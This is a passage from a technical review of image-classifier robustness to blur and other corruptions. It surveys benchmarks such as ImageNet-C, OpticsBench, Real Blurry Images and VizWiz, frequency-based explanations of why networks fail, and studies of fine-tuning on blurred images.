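An average over 15 corruptions counts some abilities several times if networks that resist one corruption also tend to resist others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far this happens. They define a network's robustness to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its clean accuracy. They then train three copies of one architecture: one on clean images, one with corruption a added to half of each training batch, and one with corruption b added in the same way. If G(a→b) is the gain in robustness to b from training on a, the overlapping score is

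O(a, b) = max{0, ½ [G(a→b) / G(b→b) + G(b→a) / G(a→a)]}.

A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and 0 means that neither helps on balance.

Suppose an ordinary network has a robustness of 0.5 to defocus and 0.6 to motion blur, and training on either blur raises robustness to that blur to 0.9. Training on defocus raises robustness to motion blur to 0.75, which is half of the possible gain of 0.3. Training on motion blur raises robustness to defocus to 0.6, which is a quarter of the possible gain of 0.4. The overlapping score is the average of these two fractions, 0.375, so it does not show that transfer is stronger from defocus to motion blur than in the other direction.

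Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two architectures, and got similar results from both. Blur, noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage texture, overlapped substantially. They then split the 15 corruptions into the eight with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. DeepAugment, a training method that distorts images by passing them through deliberately damaged image-processing networks, lowered the mean CE by 22 points on the first group and 10 on the second. Three other methods showed the same imbalance. The first group's higher starting CE, 81% compared with 73%, may explain part of the imbalance, but that difference is too small to explain a gain twice as large.

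They propose adding a corruption to a test set only if it doesn't overlap with any corruption already in the set. They found two that ImageNet-C doesn't cover at all: a plain border around the image and a plain square over part of it. Three of the four methods made networks worse on both.

Leaving out overlapping corruptions suits a test of general robustness better than a test of blur. Under a strict version of this rule, a set that contained defocus could not include motion blur if the two overlapped even slightly, yet a maker of hand-held cameras needs figures for both. The speckle-noise result also shows that corruptions in one overlapping group can behave very differently.

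### Tests closer to real optics

A real lens rarely blurs a point of light into an even disk. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, calculated the kernels for their test set, OpticsBench, from the physics of light waves. A perfect lens makes the wave from a point converge on one spot, but aberrations delay parts of the wave. The researchers built up this delay from standard shapes called Zernike polynomials and used a Fourier transform to convert it into a kernel. The kernel depends on the wavelength, so it differs for red, green and blue, and edges in the blurred image have coloured fringes.

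OpticsBench has four corruptions: astigmatism, coma, trefoil (a three-cornered smear) and a mix of defocus with spherical aberration. Müller and colleagues adjusted each kernel to be about as blurry as the ImageNet-C disk of the same severity, so any difference in accuracy should come mainly from the kernels' shape and colour. They tested 70 networks on a million images, and the ranking of the networks changed from one kernel type to another. A network chosen for its accuracy under disk blur may therefore be the wrong one for a lens with astigmatism.

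At severity 5, astigmatism lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by almost 65 points and that of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment by 52. Müller and colleagues caution that blur this strong is an upper bound for a whole photograph, though it may affect the image of a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall.

OpticsBench still blurs the whole image equally, whereas real defocus depends on distance. If a simple lens is focused at distance s, the diameter of the blur disk for an object at distance d is proportional to |d − s| / d. With the focus at 1 metre, an object at 2 metres gets half as much blur as one very far away, and an object at 4 metres gets three-quarters. A photograph can therefore show a sharp cup in front of a blurred kitchen, or the reverse if the camera focuses on the background. In the second case, a classifier that relies on the background could label the photograph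 correctly by recognising the kitchen rather than the cup.

Kar and colleagues created 3D Common Corruptions to add this kind of geometry to the ImageNet-C approach. Müller and colleagues note that it includes changes in field of view and camera position as well as defocus that varies with depth. They also point out that beyond a certain distance, several metres for a typical car lens, all objects are about equally blurred. Depth should therefore matter more for close-ups taken with a phone than for distant traffic.

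In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a camera instead of simulating changes to images. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lights on and off and with different apertures, shutter speeds and sensor sensitivities (ISO). The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. Standard data augmentation did not prepare networks for these changes. Adding some of the photographs to training improved accuracy on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. Choosing suitable camera settings could also improve accuracy a great deal.

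ImageNet-ES provides less evidence about blur than its camera settings suggest. The pictures being photographed were flat and still, so there was no background for a wide aperture to blur and no movement for a slow shutter to smear. The settings probably changed brightness and noise far more than sharpness.

### Photographs that were already blurred

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected Real Blurry Images, 1,000 Flickr photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes, by searching for each class name with the word "blurry". The table gives error rates on this set and the average error over the four ImageNet-C blurs. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of about 14 million images. AugMix is a training method that mixes several altered copies of an image, including shifted ones.

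| Network | ImageNet-C blurs | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 58% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 with both | 45% | 51.7% |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that simulated blur tracks real blur. The ten networks they tested rank similarly on both, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 between the two sets of error rates. However, the gains were smaller on real blur. AugMix and DeepAugment together removed 20 points of error on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur. With either method alone, about two-fifths of the gain carried over, compared with nearly two-thirds for the larger network and for the extra training data. One explanation is that the two training methods partly resemble the ImageNet-C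 corruptions. With 1,000 photographs, though, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, by Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, presents VizWiz-Classification, a set of 8,900 images covering 200 ImageNet categories. Blind people took the pictures with their phones to find out what was in front of them, so the flaws were accidental. When people upload a photograph and call it blurry, the blur may be intentional. An image in VizWiz-Classification counts as blurred if at least two of five reviewers marked it so, and 2,528 images qualify.

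Two researchers tested 100 networks on VizWiz images and counted an answer as correct if it matched any object in the picture. On average, accuracy was about 6 points lower on blurred images than on unflawed ones, and 14.6 points lower on rotated images. Both drops are smaller than the drop of about 32 points between ImageNet and the unflawed VizWiz images, so the unfamiliar style of photograph lowered accuracy far more than blur did.

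The 6 points probably understate the effect of blur. An image entered the set only if at least two of five people had named the same object when describing it. That requirement would have excluded many of the blurriest photographs, including some that a good classifier might have recognised.

### Whether synthetic results predict real ones

A year before Real Blurry Images appeared, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The natural shifts came from differences between real collections of photographs, such as ImageNetV2, a later attempt to recreate the ImageNet validation set. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception. It helped in several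 cases but left most of the performance gap.

Effective robustness corrects for clean accuracy, so that a model doesn't look robust merely because it is more accurate overall. A fitted line predicts a model's accuracy on the new test set from its accuracy on ImageNet, and effective robustness is how far the model's actual accuracy is above that line. If the line predicts 60% and the model scores 63%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

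Hendrycks and colleagues offered their blur results as evidence against Taori and colleagues. They compared plain error rates for a handful of networks, which is a weaker design, but better clean accuracy cannot explain one of the gains they found. On real blur, the ResNet-50 trained with both methods had an error rate 7 percentage points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50, even though its clean error was slightly higher (24.2% compared with 23.9%).

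The two findings are compatible because the shifts differ. Recollected photographs vary in subject, style and composition together, and there is no obvious reason why training on distorted textures would help with most of these changes. Hendrycks and colleagues saw the same limit in their own tests. Their network, trained on North American shopfronts, misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from the same region but 56.7% of French ones, and no training method they tried helped much. The general claim that synthetic robustness does not transfer is therefore too strong for blur, but success on blur is weak evidence of robustness to other natural shifts.

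Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari later tested the link for blur with 90 networks. For each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet-C blurs, accuracy on blurred VizWiz photographs rose by only 0.42 points. They suspect that researchers have over-optimised their methods for synthetic corruptions. But the slope could also be below 1 because much of the error on VizWiz has nothing to do with blur, and because many ImageNet-C images are blurrier than anything in VizWiz, so learning to classify them may help little with milder blur.

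The comparison within VizWiz avoids some of these problems. Training methods meant to improve robustness added almost nothing to accuracy on flawed images beyond what a network's accuracy on unflawed images predicts (0.04 points of effective robustness). This is the strongest evidence against transfer, but "flawed" covers every kind of problem, and bad framing was more common than blur. ImageNet-C contains nothing like bad framing, so the result does not show that the methods fail on blur in particular.

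Most of these networks date from before 2023, and later work has narrowed the question but not settled it. Müller and colleagues (2023) found with OpticsBench that results on disk blur only weakly predict results even on other simulated lens blur. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) gives indirect evidence in the other direction. Its method scores a model using only clean ImageNet images, by checking whether the model's outputs are more alike for two images of the same class than for two images of different classes. Across 27 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.984 with accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, and of at least 0.905 with accuracy on ImageNet-C.

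Because the ImageNet-C and ObjectNet rankings both follow a third ranking this closely, the rank correlation between them must be at least 0.81 for these models. After correcting for clean accuracy, Mahbub and Biswas report correlations with the third ranking of 0.935 for ObjectNet and 0.662 for ImageNet-C, which still imply a correlation of at least 0.35 between the two. Some robustness beyond clean accuracy therefore seems to be common to synthetic and natural shifts. But the 27 models differ mainly in architecture and pretraining, not in whether they were trained on distorted images, and the ImageNet-C figure averages over all 15 corruptions, so a network could do well on it and still fail on blur.

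## Why blur makes classifiers fail

The main explanation is that networks learn to rely on fine detail in their training images. In sharp photographs, detail such as fur, feathers or wood grain helps to predict the label, and training rewards a network for using any pattern that does so. Nothing penalises the network for depending on detail that a slightly worse camera would not capture. When blur removes that detail, the network makes mistakes even though the object's outline is still visible.

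Suppose a classifier separates cats from teapots by adding an outline score and a texture score. A cat's outline scores +1 and a teapot's −1, while fur scores +2 and a smooth surface −2. A sharp cat scores +3 and a sharp teapot −3, so the classifier makes no mistakes in training. In a blurred photograph, the fur looks like a smooth surface. The cat now scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier labels it a teapot. Removing detail can therefore create evidence for the wrong class.

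A classifier that used only the outline would get both versions of the cat right, but training would not favour it because its loss is higher. The usual training loss for a cat, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.31 for this classifier and 0.05 for the one that uses both cues.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, suggest that networks may fail under distribution shift simply because they have no reason to be robust. They cite an experiment on pictures of handwritten digits in which the position of a single added pixel gave away the label. Networks trained on these pictures did badly once the pixel was gone. Fine detail in photographs is a more natural cue than a planted pixel, but a network that depends on it has the same weakness. (Blur also upsets the statistics that many networks use to normalise their internal signals, a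 separate problem that can be corrected at test time.)

### What a network can learn from each frequency range

This explanation holds only if fine detail predicts labels well. Yin and colleagues checked this by training and testing ImageNet networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps only frequencies below a cutoff, and a high-pass filter keeps only frequencies above a cutoff.

With a severe high-pass filter, networks exceeded 50% accuracy on images in which people can see almost nothing. The researchers had to rescale the brightness values to make the remaining patterns visible. With a severe low-pass filter, networks exceeded 30% on images that look like blobs of colour. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy.

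These networks had nothing else to learn from, so the results show which frequencies carry usable information, but not which ones an ordinary network uses. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, came closer to answering that by testing 48 networks on filtered images without retraining them. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 63% of its clean accuracy, averaged over four cutoffs, when only low frequencies remained. When only high frequencies remained, even the best of the 48 networks averaged 9% accuracy. Ordinary networks thus lose a lot of accuracy without fine detail, but they can barely classify images from fine detail alone.

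### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues also measured which frequencies disturb a trained network. The procedure for making what they call a Fourier heat map is:

1. Choose one wave, defined by its horizontal and vertical frequency, and scale it to a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values).
2. Add it to every test image, or subtract it, choosing at random for each colour channel.
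3. Measure the network's error rate on these images and plot it as one point, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map.
4. Repeat for the other frequencies.

Every wave has the same norm, so differences across the map reflect the network's sensitivity to frequency rather than the strength of the disturbance. On ImageNet the norm was 15.7, which changes a typical pixel in a 224×224 image by about 7% of the brightness range.

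On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a normally trained network was highly sensitive to added waves of all but the lowest frequencies. Some of these waves cut ImageNet accuracy to below 30%, although a person would still recognise the picture. Adversarially trained networks showed a very different pattern of sensitivity. The ImageNet test covered only waves at least about seven pixels long, so much of the sensitivity it measured was to patterns that a mild blur weakens but does not remove.

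### The high-frequency energy fraction

To compare corruptions with each other, Yin and colleagues measured how much of the change each one makes to an image is at high frequencies. If X is the original image, C(X) the corrupted one and H a high-pass filter, the high-frequency energy fraction is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

averaged over test images and severities. Random pixel noise has a high fraction because it is spread evenly over all frequencies. The filter that Yin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 keeps 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, so noise has a fraction of about 0.71 at any strength, ignoring the clipping of very bright and dark pixels. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. When Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, plotted the spectra of the ImageNet-C corruptions at the mildest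 severity, noise and blur were both stronger at high frequencies than fog, frost, brightness and contrast.

The fraction of blur's energy at high frequencies depends heavily on the blur's strength, and averaging over severities hides this. For example, an image might combine a broad wave that repeats every 20 pixels with a contrast of 100 and a fine wave that repeats every 4 pixels with a contrast of 10. Gaussian blur with σ = 1 removes about 4.8 from the broad wave's contrast and 7.1 from the fine wave's. If the filter H keeps only the fine wave, the fraction is 7.1² / (4.8² + 7.1²), or about 0.68. With σ = 4, the blur removes 55 from the broad wave and all 10 from the fine one, and the fraction drops to 0.03. Natural images also have most of their energy at low frequencies, so strong blur can count as a low-frequency corruption by this measure.

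### Ignoring noise and coping without detail

Blur removes detail from an image, so a network must recognise the object from what is left. Noise adds false detail that the network must ignore. Researchers often group the two together as high-frequency corruptions, but a network could learn to handle one without the other.

Yin and colleagues ran a test relevant to both. They trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images passed through a low-pass filter that removed all wavelengths shorter than about ten pixels. They trained another ResNet-50 on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over severities.

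| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% |
| Zoom blur | 36.6% | 36.5% | 41.8% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 25 points on noisy images but by less than 3 on defocused ones, and it left accuracy on zoom-blurred images unchanged. One plausible reason is that noise leaves strong edges sharp, so the network could keep relying on them, whereas blur softens them. Accuracy improved more on glass blur, perhaps because glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random, which adds something like noise.

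The low-pass filter showed the opposite pattern, gaining 8 points on defocus and only 4 on noise. The small gain on noise is surprising because the filter lets through only about 4% of the noise energy. Apparently, a network that has never trained on noise is sensitive to even a little of it at the frequencies the network still uses.

The filtered network's accuracy on clean images is good evidence for the main explanation. It scored 70.8% without any detail finer than ten pixels, only about 5 points less than the ordinary network. Most of the fine detail that ordinary networks depend on is therefore replaceable, which agrees with the earlier result that VGG-16 recovered nearly all its accuracy on defocused images after training on them. The filtered network still lost 13 points under defocus because stronger defocus also weakens frequencies that the filter keeps.

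The filter lowered accuracy on fog by 17 points. A different filter, which removed only a few of the lowest frequencies, had the reverse effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowering it on defocus from 50.2% to 44.1%. The frequency account predicts this if a network does worse when a corruption affects the frequencies it has been pushed to use.

### Texture and local shape

A related explanation is that networks recognise objects by their texture, while people use shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) using images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images by applying the texture of one picture to the shape in another. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape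 for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Local patterns are also enough to do well on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that used only 9×9-pixel patches, with no information about how they fit together, included the right class in its top five predictions for 70.0% of images.

Geirhos and colleagues then created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time and was more accurate than the ordinary network under almost every distortion they tried.

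Blur was the exception, as the shape-biased network did worse than the ordinary one under low-pass filtering, possibly because paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet kept less of its clean accuracy on low-pass images than the ordinary ResNet-50 did (56% compared with 63%).

The result makes sense because texture and high frequency are different properties. Texture is a pattern that repeats across a region, and it can be coarse. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, count a picture filled with bottles as a texture. The crisp outline of a shape, on the other hand, contains high frequencies, and blur softens it. A network that recognises shapes by their crisp outlines is therefore shape-biased but still vulnerable to blur.

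*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the texture account. It points out that the images with conflicting shape and texture had texture across the background as well as on the object, and that the texture often included pieces of outline. In the human experiment, people answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. A preference between two conflicting cues also does not measure how much a network relies on either one.

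Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but largely preserves edges. They suppressed local shape by cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 28% with local shape suppressed, while people kept 98% and 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the edges and parts of an object.

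The 80% figure may be an overestimate, because the pictures covered only 16 broad categories and were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average accuracy kept without texture was 62%, although local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Shuffling the pieces also creates false edges, which could disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

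On one measure of edge preservation, where 1 is perfect, the bilateral filter scored 0.86 and a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 scored 0.58. Blur damages both texture and local edges, so it should hurt a network that relies on either. A fall in accuracy under blur therefore does not show which of them the network was using.

### Where the frequency account fails

Training on noise with the same spectrum as a corruption does not always help against that corruption, so frequency is not all that matters. Yin and colleagues measured the average strength of fog at each frequency, generated random noise to match, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with this "fog noise" added. Accuracy on real fog fell at every severity.

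| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training made the network less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves, which improved its heat map, but its accuracy on fog got much worse. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

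Saikia and colleagues later found that training on the right low-frequency change can help. They took a network trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes and trained it further on images with altered contrast. Accuracy improved on fog, frost, brightness changes and some kinds of noise, with no loss on clean images, but it fell on blur. Altering a picture's contrast resembles the effect of fog far more than adding random noise does, even when the noise has a matching spectrum.

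The heat map and the high-frequency energy fraction have the same limit for blur. Both measure how strong a disturbance is at each frequency, but not how it relates to the image. At each frequency, blur removes a fixed share of the image's content, so the change depends entirely on the image, while noise with the same average spectrum is unrelated to it. The two measures are useful for choosing what to test, but they cannot replace a test on blurred images.

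### Whether these biases predict generalisation

Earlier studies often compared networks that differed in both architecture and the image features they relied on, which makes it hard to tell which difference mattered. All 48 networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's study were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without outside data. They differed only in how they were trained. The methods included various kinds of data augmentation, adversarial training, training on Stylized-ImageNet and improved standard recipes.

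The researchers measured each network's shape bias, its low-frequency and high-frequency biases (each the share of clean accuracy it kept on filtered images), and its critical band (the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition). They compared these measures with accuracy on four kinds of test: images similar to ImageNet's, corrupted or unusually difficult images, sketches and other artistic renditions, and adversarial perturbations.

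No single bias explained all four kinds of generalisation. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary images. Across all the networks, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with most kinds of generalisation, but it was associated with better adversarial robustness. Among the networks without adversarial training, it was moderately correlated with everything except accuracy on ordinary images. High-frequency bias was associated with better results on everything except adversarial perturbations, although the gains levelled off or reversed after a point.

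The study behind that last finding tested much more than blur, so the finding conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that fine detail makes networks fragile. Its corruption score averages ImageNet-C with two other test sets, so blur contributes only a small part of it. Low-frequency bias is itself close to a blur test, since it measures how well a network performs when fine detail is missing. The weak correlations therefore mean that performance without fine detail is a poor guide to generalisation overall, not that reliance on fine detail is harmless under blur. Gavrikov and Keuper also caution that their correlations cannot establish causes, and that the benefit of high-frequency bias might come from quirks of the datasets.

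### Transformers and other kinds of images

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers might depend less on fine detail because they use self-attention, which combines information from different tiles of an image. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025) cites several studies in which self-attention mainly captured low frequencies and convolution mainly captured high ones. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites an argument that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter whose effect grows with each layer. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that adversarial perturbations against transformers do much of their damage at low and middle frequencies.

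Self-attention smooths differences between tiles, but this does not mean that transformers withstand blur, because the network has already encoded the detail inside each tile by then and can still use it. The measurements are mixed. In Burgert and colleagues' test, a transformer kept 92% of its accuracy without texture, compared with 80% for a ResNet-50 with basic training, 87% for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, and 93% for ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network. Training seems to account for much of the difference between the transformer and the basic ResNet-50. In the study of cell images described earlier, both transformers lost a larger share of their score to strong blur than the ResNet did.

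Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They divided the spectrum into patches, kept a random 60% of them, and measured the network's loss on training images that contained only those frequencies. They repeated this many times, kept the best sets for each class, and then searched within those sets using smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

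Both convolutional networks and transformers recognised some classes from these frequencies alone. In the most extreme case, a small ResNet identified 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens but 94% of the filtered ones. This high hit rate could be partly because the filter makes any picture look like a window screen, so the strongest examples should be treated with some caution.

Relying on a few frequencies did not always hurt accuracy. On ImageNet-C, networks generally did better on the classes with such shortcuts than on the others, because the corruptions left much of the relevant texture in place. The compact transformer with the most shortcuts also scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 of nearly equal clean accuracy. On artistic renditions, whose textures differ, networks did worse on the shortcut classes. The effect of blur therefore depends on whether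 it removes the frequencies a network uses.

The frequencies a classifier relies on depend on the training images as well as the network. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images of tissue samples, textiles, ground surfaces and other subjects classified by fine texture. Even though fine texture determined the class, a ResNet-50 got most of its accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers attribute to background features such as shading. Small transformers behaved similarly. Gaussian blur at the mildest severity barely affected the ResNet-50, while fog reduced its accuracy by as much as 70%.

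This network withstood mild blur because it made little use of the detail that defines the classes. When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images, accuracy on unblurred images rose by up to 10%. Accuracy on blurred images rose in some cases and fell in others, because the network had learned more informative features but depended on detail that blur damages.

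## Training on blurred images

The most direct way to prepare a classifier for blur is to train it on blurred images. In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues did this by fine-tuning VGG-16, which means training the already trained network further on new images. They ran three epochs (passes through the ImageNet training set), two at a learning rate of 0.001 and one at 0.0001. They either left each image in a batch of 128 sharp or blurred it with its own kernel, drawn from a chosen set.

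As in their tests, they blurred each image with its shorter side at 384 pixels and then shrank it to 256, so each kernel always reached the network at the same size. To vary the size of objects without changing the blur, they sometimes started from 356 or 410 pixels and shrank the image by the same factor, which made objects about 7% smaller or larger.

### Which blurs to include

Each column of the table is one network, and the figures are top-five accuracy at scale 256. The mix of four radii was 20% sharp images and 20% images blurred at each radius. The camera-shake network trained on 20% sharp images and 80% shaken ones, made with 10,000 random kernels, none of which were used in the test.

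| Test images | Original | Sharp + radius 4 | Sharp + radius 8 | Sharp + radii 2, 4, 6, 8 | Radius 8 only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88% | 91.36% | 91.03% | 90.59% | 16.10% | 90.56% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.48% | 89.84% | 85.39% | 89.44% | 67.03% | 87.79% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 60.97% | 66.90% | 87.88% | 87.01% | 88.43% | 82.36% |
| Camera shake | 69.02% | 73.18% | 79.60% | 80.78% | 60.52% | 88.84% |
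| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.32% | 81.09% | 80.62% | 80.66% | 28.02% | 88.52% |

Fine-tuning on the mix of four radii raised accuracy at radius 8 by 26 points, closing about 87% of the gap to the original network's score on sharp images. Accuracy on sharp images fell by 0.29 points. Predictions at radius 8 also became more confident, with their mean entropy falling from 3.80 to 1.66, so an application that used high entropy to detect blur would need a new threshold.

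The network described earlier, which was trained only on images blurred at radius 8, classified 16.10% of sharp images correctly. Including sharp images in the training set raised this to 91.03% and lowered accuracy at radius 8 by half a point. The low accuracy on sharp images therefore came from leaving them out of training, not from training on blurred images.

Two of the mixtures even scored slightly higher on sharp images than the original network. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that moderate blur acts as ordinary data augmentation. However, they report no network fine-tuned on sharp images alone, so the three extra epochs of training might have produced the gain without any blur.

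Enlarging blurred images was still a disadvantage after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at scale 512 raised accuracy at radius 8 from 22.52% to 81.54%, still 5 points below the network fine-tuned at scale 256, and lowered accuracy on sharp images by 3 points. Averaging two networks, each fine-tuned at its own scale, gave 91.10% on sharp images and 87.09% at radius 8. These gains over the single network at scale 256 are probably too small to justify storing and running a second network.

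Recovery was also much less complete in semantic segmentation, a task that needs precise positions because the network labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Radius-8 defocus cut this score from 70.0% to 23.1%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%, recovering about 42% of the loss. Blur smears the boundaries that the network has to locate, so some of the missing information may be unrecoverable.

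### Transfer between kinds of blur

The table also shows how well training on one blur prepares a network for another, which can be measured as the gain on an unseen blur as a share of the gain from training on that blur directly. Training on sharp images and radius 4 achieved about a fifth of the gain from direct training at radius 8. Training on sharp images and radius 8 achieved nearly half of the gain from direct training at radius 4. Radius 4 lies between the two conditions the second network was trained on, whereas radius 8 leaves less detail than any image the first network was trained on.

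Camera-shake training transferred best. It achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain on radius-8 defocus and raised accuracy on horizontal motion from 83.32% to 88.52%. The defocus mix achieved about three-fifths of the possible gain on camera shake but lowered accuracy on horizontal motion to 80.66%. Every network trained on defocus lost accuracy on horizontal motion.

Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this loss to the direction of the blur. Unlike a disk, a horizontal streak softens some edges and leaves others crisp. A network trained only on sharp and defocused images has no examples of that combination. Random camera paths often produce it, because many run further in one direction than another, and they also spread light widely enough to resemble defocus. This would explain the one-sided transfer, although the experiment did not test it separately. A training set for unknown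 blur should therefore include directional kernels, not just disks of different sizes.

### Features common to sharp and blurred images

A network that handles both sharp and blurred images could contain a specialised part for each, or it could extract features that both share. Vasiljevic and colleagues looked for shared features by giving VGG-16 a sharp and a defocused version of an example image. At five depths, they recorded which channels were active at each position and counted the differences between the two versions. In the original network, the patterns differed at every depth. After fine-tuning, they still differed in the early layers but were similar at the fifth depth and, to a lesser extent, at the fourth.

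Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, examined the same question on 1,600 images. They trained AlexNet from scratch to recognise 16 everyday categories, once on sharp images alone and once with half of the images blurred (σ = 4). They measured the correlation between a layer's responses to the sharp and blurred versions of the same image. In the first layer, the correlation was 0.76 for the network trained on sharp images and 0.84 for the one trained on both. It fell through the following convolutional layers of the network trained on sharp images but stayed high in the other.

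Part of the benefit thus comes from first-layer filters that respond to coarser patterns, but most of it seems to arise later. When Yoshihara and colleagues replaced the first layer with fixed filters, training on both kinds of image still produced similar responses in the layers above. The high first-layer correlations need not contradict the early differences in VGG-16, because a count of active channels changes as much when a weak response switches off as when a strong one does, while a correlation depends mostly on the strong responses.

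To test whether the shared features extend to new objects, Yoshihara and colleagues trained a network on sharp and blurred pictures of 15 categories, but only sharp pictures of one other. The network recognised 78% of blurred pictures in the 15 categories and 19% in the other, which is three times the chance level of 6.25% but still far too low to be useful. When they withheld blurred pictures of eight categories, accuracy on blurred pictures of those eight fell to 5%.

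The second result probably occurred because blur had become a clue to the label. If half of the categories never appear blurred in training, a blurred training image always belongs to the other half, and the network can reduce its training error by learning this. Collecting blurred photographs of only some classes could create the same problem. Blurring images in software avoids it, because every class can have the same proportion of images with each type of blur.

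### Transfer to other distortions

Geirhos and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about transfer in their 2018 comparison of networks with people. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on one distortion at a time, again with 16 categories, and picked the distortion's strength at random from the levels used in the test. Each network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, but the training slightly improved performance on a few other distortions and worsened it on others. The table compares people, a network trained on ordinary colour images and one trained on images with Gaussian blur.

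| Test images | People | Trained on colour images | Trained on blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 7 | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Phase noise (randomly shifted image waves) | 57.4% | 23.3% | 46.6% |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| High-pass filter | 48.5% | 18.9% | 11.9% |
| Uniform pixel noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 7.3% |

Training on blurred images improved accuracy on some other distortions, so the summary that training on one distortion does not generally help on others is somewhat too harsh for blur. Accuracy doubled on phase noise and tripled on low contrast. The blurred training images were greyscale, as were the test images for those two distortions, but this explains little of the improvement. A network trained on undistorted greyscale images scored only 28.3% on phase noise and 14.2% on low contrast. Blur training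 did not help with pixel noise, on which the network stayed close to chance.

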